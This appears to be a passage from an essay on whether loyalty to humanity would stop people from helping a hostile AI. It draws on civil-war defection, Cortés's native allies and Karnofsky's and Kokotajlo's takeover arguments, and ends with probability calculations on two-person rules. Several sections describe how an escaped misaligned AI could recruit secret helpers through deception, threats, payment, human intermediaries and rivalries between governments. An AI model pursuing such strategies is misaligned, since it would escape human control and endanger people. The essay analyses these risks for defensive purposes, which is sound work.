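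AI can also weaken ties between people even when they don't use it as a friend. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. Most of them used AI mainly to get work done. The fourteen-day group became slightly less lonely and spent more time with other people, partly because they asked people for help they would otherwise have got from AI.

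Some users have gone further and campaigned for a particular AI. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's GPT-4o model with GPT-5. Many users protested online, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. The protesters were defending something they cared about against a company's decision, and they gave up little by doing so. Most presumably saw no conflict between keeping GPT-4o and being loyal to other people.

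### The gap between these tasks and helping a hostile AI

No one in these experiments knowingly helped a machine that was trying to harm humanity. Fraune's robots were playing a guessing game, and the supposed AI in the bargaining experiment was bargaining over a few points. A student who spared a robot some noise might turn against it if its side were killing people. A common threat might also unite people more than reading an article about robot workers does.

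But the experiments also left out much of what led people to defect in civil wars, such as having relatives held hostage, being offered the only wage in a ruined district, or getting protection from gunmen. We therefore can't tell whether these experiments overstate or understate how many people would help a hostile AI.

Researchers could get closer by showing participants a player who has been taking money from other people, and then letting that player offer to buy information about where the rest of the money is. Half of the participants would think the player was human and half would think it was an AI. If fewer people sold information to the AI, the difference would measure how much shared humanity discourages collaboration, much as the Afghan survey measured ethnic bias by changing the police official's ethnicity. Nobody seems to have run such an experiment. It would still involve only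 small sums, and participants would face no danger because ethics committees would not allow threats against their families.

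## Would shared humanity stop people from siding with an AI?

A misaligned AI that had escaped its makers' control couldn't legally own a building or, without robots, move physical objects, both of which almost any adult can do. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about risks from AI, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes) that hostile AI systems might therefore recruit human allies to hold property and computers for them, where nobody else could switch them off. Politicians or company heads could also use their authority on an AI's behalf. Karnofsky expects that AI systems would recruit people through deception and threats, but also through sincere promises of better treatment once the AI was in charge.

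An AI might not need people for their labour. Using a forecast of computing costs, Karnofsky estimates that whoever trained the first AI with roughly human abilities could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, a number equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. Turkey needed tens of thousands of village guards because each could watch only one place. An AI with that many copies would need people mainly for tasks that only a person is allowed or physically able to do, and a handful might be enough.

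Its helpers would therefore have more in common with the Vietcong's secret informers than with the kadyrovtsy.

### The argument from civil wars

The evidence from civil wars suggests an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Ethnic boundaries did not prevent collaboration with the other side.
2. The causes of defection did not depend on ethnicity.
3. The same causes could arise between people and an AI.
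4. A boundary between humans and AI would therefore not prevent collaboration either.

Ethnic boundaries did not stop everyone from collaborating, but the Afghan survey about informing showed that they made a difference, and even in Chechnya and Algeria only around 2 per cent of the population fought for the other side. The wars therefore support the claim that some people would side with an AI against other humans, but not that shared humanity would have no effect. Those people might be enough for an AI that needed only a few helpers, but perhaps not for one that needed an army.

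The claim that the causes didn't depend on ethnicity is mostly right, since fear, pay and revenge can move anyone. Peruvian peasants who joined the Shining Path and later fought it were responding to whoever controlled their valley, much as people did in ethnic wars. But some of the most effective recruitment methods used ties within the ethnic group, and defectors usually joined a side that already included people like them. Chechen commanders brought their clansmen with them, and Iraqi Kurds served in battalions drawn from a single tribe. In Northern Ireland, few Catholics joined the local regiment, which was overwhelmingly Protestant.

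An AI could get around this by using human intermediaries. Someone who would never take orders from a machine might take them from a colleague or an official of his own country, just as some Afghans were more willing to talk to a policeman of their own ethnic group. Recruiting that intermediary would be harder, but it would only have to be done once.

It is less clear that all the causes of defection could arise with an AI. The motives seem easy to reproduce, because an AI could pay people, threaten them or exploit their quarrels. But large-scale defection also required a patron that controlled territory and wanted local helpers. Governments often met both conditions, since even a strong army needed local people to tell rebels from their neighbours. An AI might not meet both at once. A weak AI in hiding would badly want human help but couldn't protect its helpers from the police, and by the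 time it could protect them, it might have machines to do their work.

An AI could for a time have a secure base, perhaps with a government's backing, and still need people. How long this lasted would depend largely on how quickly machines replaced people in physical work. People could help in secret much earlier, because a helper nobody suspects doesn't need protection. The argument is therefore much stronger for a few secret collaborators than for human militias fighting openly on an AI's side.

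### Cortés and his allies

Writers on AI cite a conquest, rather than a civil war, as a precedent for people helping an alien power. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) pointed out that Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men and defeated an empire of several million people in little more than two years. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in May 1521, he had between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies and about 1,000 Spaniards, who made up about 1 per cent of the force.

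Kokotajlo was answering people who thought an AI would need godlike technology to take over the world. He argued that the Spaniards' better weapons did not give them enough of an advantage over the Aztecs to explain the result, and that the Spaniards won largely through diplomacy. On this view, an AI takeover might look less like a war between humans and robots than like a war between two groups of humans, one of them with AI advisers. If that group won, the advisers might by then be the real rulers. In a short talk on the same subject, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

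He said that he was not a historian and that a few case studies prove nothing about AI. His other two examples, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and the Portuguese commander Afonso in the Indian Ocean, also succeeded with local allies, but he chose all three because they had succeeded. When someone asked him about conquistadors who failed, he guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

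Critics also objected that smallpox was responsible for much of the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo first conceded that his conclusion might hold only in times of chaos, then took that back after reading three long histories. This dispute matters more for whether a small force can win than for whether people will help it. Smallpox killed people on all sides, and it can't by itself explain why so many of the survivors fought alongside the Spaniards.

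The most important allies came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer. At first the Tlaxcalans fought Cortés. According to Hassig's *Xicotencatl*, they reduced him to about 250 Spaniards and ten wounded horses, and would have beaten him if they had kept fighting. But the Tlaxcalans were taking losses too, and their rulers disagreed about what to do. Tlaxcala was a confederacy of four provinces, each with its own king. The army's commander, Xicotencatl the Younger, was the son of one of the two strongest kings and the main rival of the other, Maxixcatl. Xicotencatl wanted to keep fighting, but the rulers overruled him and made peace.

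The number of Cortés's allies is therefore a poor guide to how many people chose to help him. Hassig points out that whole states made these alliances, even when some of their people opposed the Spaniards. A few rulers decided, and their armies followed. If a government allied itself with an AI, it could also bring along millions of people who would have refused if asked individually.

The allies' support also depended on who was winning. After the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in a single battle on 30 June 1521, many of Cortés's allies went home, and nobody punished them for it.

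### Whether the Tlaxcalans betrayed anyone

Some later Mexicans called the Tlaxcalans traitors, but historians object to the label. The archaeologist David Carballo calls their treason a myth in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021). Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* explains that people in the region had no shared indigenous identity before the Europeans came, and that the idea of Tlaxcalan treason arose with modern ideas of one. Publishers Weekly's review of the historian Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* describes the conquest as in many respects a civil war between natives.

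The Tlaxcalans and the Mexica, the people of Tenochtitlan, both spoke Nahuatl, and Indigenous Mexico's *Indigenous Tlaxcala* reports that they had a common origin. But they were old enemies, and neither expected loyalty from the other. Navarrete (2021), in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan*, describes Cortés's coalition as a collection of armies with their own commanders and aims. The Tlaxcalans wanted to end a bloody rivalry in their favour, while the people of Chalco, who had been conquered fifty years earlier, wanted to free themselves. Defeating the Mexica was almost the only aim they all shared.

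This objection weakens the precedent in one way. If the Tlaxcalans did not think of themselves and the Mexica as one people, they did not betray their own group by joining Cortés, so their alliance is not evidence that people will betray a group they feel they belong to. The civil wars are better evidence of that.

But the case is more worrying in another way, because the arrival of very strange outsiders did not make the Tlaxcalans and the Mexica feel that they were on the same side. The Spaniards came from an unknown continent with unknown animals and weapons, and the Tlaxcalans still saw the Mexica as their main enemy. The experiments in which thinking about robots slightly reduced prejudice might lead one to expect more unity.

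Whether this applies to AI depends on how much people today resemble the Mesoamericans of 1519. Almost everyone now knows that humans are a single species, and some people feel loyal to it. Films and public debate have also warned people about hostile machines for decades, while the Tlaxcalans had little chance to learn what the Spaniards would do. But much like the people of Tlaxcala and Tenochtitlan, humans today have a common origin, no common government and many old enemies among themselves.

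Cortés's allies also misjudged what they were joining. According to Carballo, empires in their world normally took tribute from defeated peoples and left them to govern themselves, so the allies did not expect the direct rule that Spain later imposed. Navarrete thinks they probably expected the Mexica to negotiate a surrender that would remove some rulers but spare most of the population. The allies judged a new kind of power by the ones they already knew, and people could make the same mistake with an AI, for instance by assuming that it would need subjects because every human ruler has.

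The Tlaxcalans could demand good terms while Cortés depended on them. After the Mexica drove him out of Tenochtitlan in 1520, the Tlaxcalans demanded more from him to renew the alliance. Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Carballo's account is less bleak, at least for Tlaxcala, which spent the rest of the sixteenth century pressing for semi-autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" while its men helped Spain conquer other peoples. A Tlaxcalan ruler who knew all this in advance might still have chosen Cortés over the Mexica.

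### Why the human boundary might be stronger

Defectors in civil wars had another side to join. A Kikuyu who joined the Home Guard could hope to live safely in a Kenya that the British still ruled. If an AI meant to kill or enslave everyone, its helpers would have no safe side to join. Kalyvas's theory predicts almost no defection to an army that is trying to destroy the defectors' entire group, and the same should be true of such an AI if people understood its intentions.

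But an AI's goals could conflict with human goals without requiring everyone's death. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that even a misaligned AI far stronger than humans would not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The paper first considers an AI that humans can credibly punish, then one that is too strong to punish but must compete with rival AIs for what humans produce, and then one that has no rivals. In the bleakest case, the AI also has no long-term stake in humanity's future.

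A potential helper would have to guess which of these situations he was in. If he believed the AI would win whatever he did, he might help it in the hope of better treatment, even if he wanted it to lose. If enough people reasoned like this, their help could make the AI win. Villagers in civil wars often joined the side they expected to win, so a threat to everyone would deter people from helping the AI much better if they thought humans could still defeat it.

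An AI also has no family, and no fellow believers like Akhmad Kadyrov's Sufis. Someone thinking of joining an AI would have no relative or preacher on its side to vouch for it, unless other people had already joined. Fondness for an AI companion is a much weaker tie than having a brother in the same unit.

Collaboration would also depend on whether people believed the AI's promises. France broke its promises to the harkis even though French officers had fought beside them for years. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a formal reason to expect worse from an AI. In its model, AIs that compete for human partners have to offer them a larger share of the gains, and each raises its bid until winning is worth no more to it than losing. But as an AI stops depending on people, the value of their cooperation falls to zero, however many AIs there are.

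The paper also considers AIs that care about human welfare, and finds that several of them could give people less than one might hope. When one AI gives to people, every AI that cares about them benefits, so each would rather another AI gave. In the model, an AI gives only if every AI that cares more about people has already given everything it has.

These results are for humanity as a single partner, so they are less useful for predicting how an AI would treat a few helpers. Rewarding ten people would take far fewer resources than supporting eight billion. The AI would be able to keep its promises to them, but it would still need a reason to do so once they stopped being useful.

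Doubts about promises matter less if the helper gets paid first. The Sons of Iraq received monthly wages, so they did not have to trust an American promise about the distant future. A person who owes money might do a single task for an AI without caring whether it would remember him. Threats require even less trust, because the victim only has to believe that the AI can carry them out.

### Why it might be weaker

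Insurgent groups claimed to speak for their people and punished those who helped the enemy, but no organisation does this for humanity. Treason laws protect only a particular state. Laws against fraud and sabotage would cover many ways of helping a hostile AI, though they would do little about a government that helped one itself.

A body with the power to punish traitors to humanity would not necessarily make people more loyal. In several of the civil wars, insurgents who punished their own people drove some of them to the other side. If no organisation hunts collaborators, nobody needs an AI to protect them from one. Frightened governments could create that need if they began to punish people on suspicion, such as those known to be attached to a chatbot.

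Rivalry between human groups may be a greater weakness. Two governments that fear each other more than they fear AI could each rely on AI systems to stay ahead and see their own systems as allies. In Kokotajlo's scenario, people who obey the AI advisers end up suppressing people who don't. Those who obey might never feel disloyal, because they would think they were fighting for their own country. The Toposa who raided the Dinka in southern Sudan were in a similar position.

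Some people might help an AI without knowing it. An Afghan villager could usually tell whether he was helping the Taliban, but someone who works over the internet may know an employer only through emails and payments, and may have no reason to suspect that the employer is an AI. Such a person would not be a defector in the ordinary sense, since defectors know that they have changed sides. But loyalty to humanity can't stop people from helping an AI if they don't realise they are doing so.

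Others might help an AI knowingly and willingly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists reasons someone might direct an AI to undermine human control, including malice and a belief that less human control would be good. It adds that some people who become attached to AI systems may want to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. According to the report, it is very uncertain how many people have such motives and whether they could direct a future AI in this way.

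A person who helped an AI because he agreed with its goals might stop if he learned that its real goals were different. That evidence might have less effect on someone who cared about the AI itself, because he might not need to share its goals to help it. He could also see a plan to shut it down as a threat to a friend.

People could also help an AI because they believed it would benefit humanity. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* treats an AI takeover as a serious risk, but argues that a takeover by a person using AI could plausibly be worse, because people often fall far short of their own moral standards, while current AI models are more patient and honest than most people. It also says that further training could make future models less kind. The essay does not recommend helping an AI seize power. But someone who accepted its argument, and thought a dictator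 was about to take over, might help the AI out of loyalty to humanity.

This would resemble what Aliyev calls ethnic responsibility. If such beliefs were common, a strong attachment to humanity could make some people more willing to help an AI. There is little evidence on how common they are.

Some people reject the idea that they owe humanity special loyalty. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* argues that utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings, could end up recommending that AIs replace humans if AIs could be happier. It also says a large fraction of people involved in AI development hold or lean towards utilitarian views. The essay attacks those views, so it may overstate their influence, and many utilitarians would reject its conclusion. But someone who accepted the conclusion would not see helping an AI as treason.

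People who say they are on humanity's side can also disagree about what that requires. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 2026) reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this idea argue that refusing would be irrational or even unethical if AI could prevent disasters better than any person. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

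Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Axios stood by its report on his views. Mills (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei opposes letting AI govern but thinks it should have more freedom in some tasks, such as driving a car, where this could save many lives. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without making different products.

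None of these people proposed helping a hostile AI, but they disagreed about how much power people should give to AI. An appeal to loyalty to humanity would not settle that disagreement, since each could claim to want what is best for humanity. Later generations may also disagree about who was loyal. Hassig writes that colonial writers called Xicotencatl a traitor for opposing the Spaniards, while Mexicans since independence have widely considered him a hero for the same reason.

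### How a few exceptions add up

Even if nearly everyone would refuse to help an AI, a few exceptions could matter. Suppose ten people hold a post that lets any one of them give an AI what it needs, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of helping. The figure is invented, since nobody has measured it for any real post.

Each person has a 0.99 chance of refusing, so the chance that all ten refuse is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 0.904. That leaves a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one helper. With 100 people in the post, the chance would be about 63 per cent.

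In both cases the average person is 99 per cent likely to refuse. The average is a poor guide to the risk because the AI needs only one willing person. The experiments on how people treat machines mostly report averages, so they can show that people generally favour humans, but not that a group of ten is safe.

Now suppose that nobody in the post can act alone, so the AI needs two of the ten to cooperate. The chance that exactly one person would help, which is no longer enough, is 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or 9.1 per cent. The chance that at least two would help is only 0.4 per cent. Requiring a second person makes the risk about 22 times smaller, even though each person is as likely to help as before.

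This large reduction depends on the ten people deciding independently. Defectors in civil wars often didn't, since many followed a commander or a relative. If a lone helper has a one in five chance of persuading a colleague, the chance of having two helpers rises from 0.4 to about 2.3 per cent. It could rise further if the AI threatened all ten people at once, or gave them all the same persuasive reason to think they were helping humanity. A rule that requires two people therefore gives more protection if they work for different managers and are not close friends.
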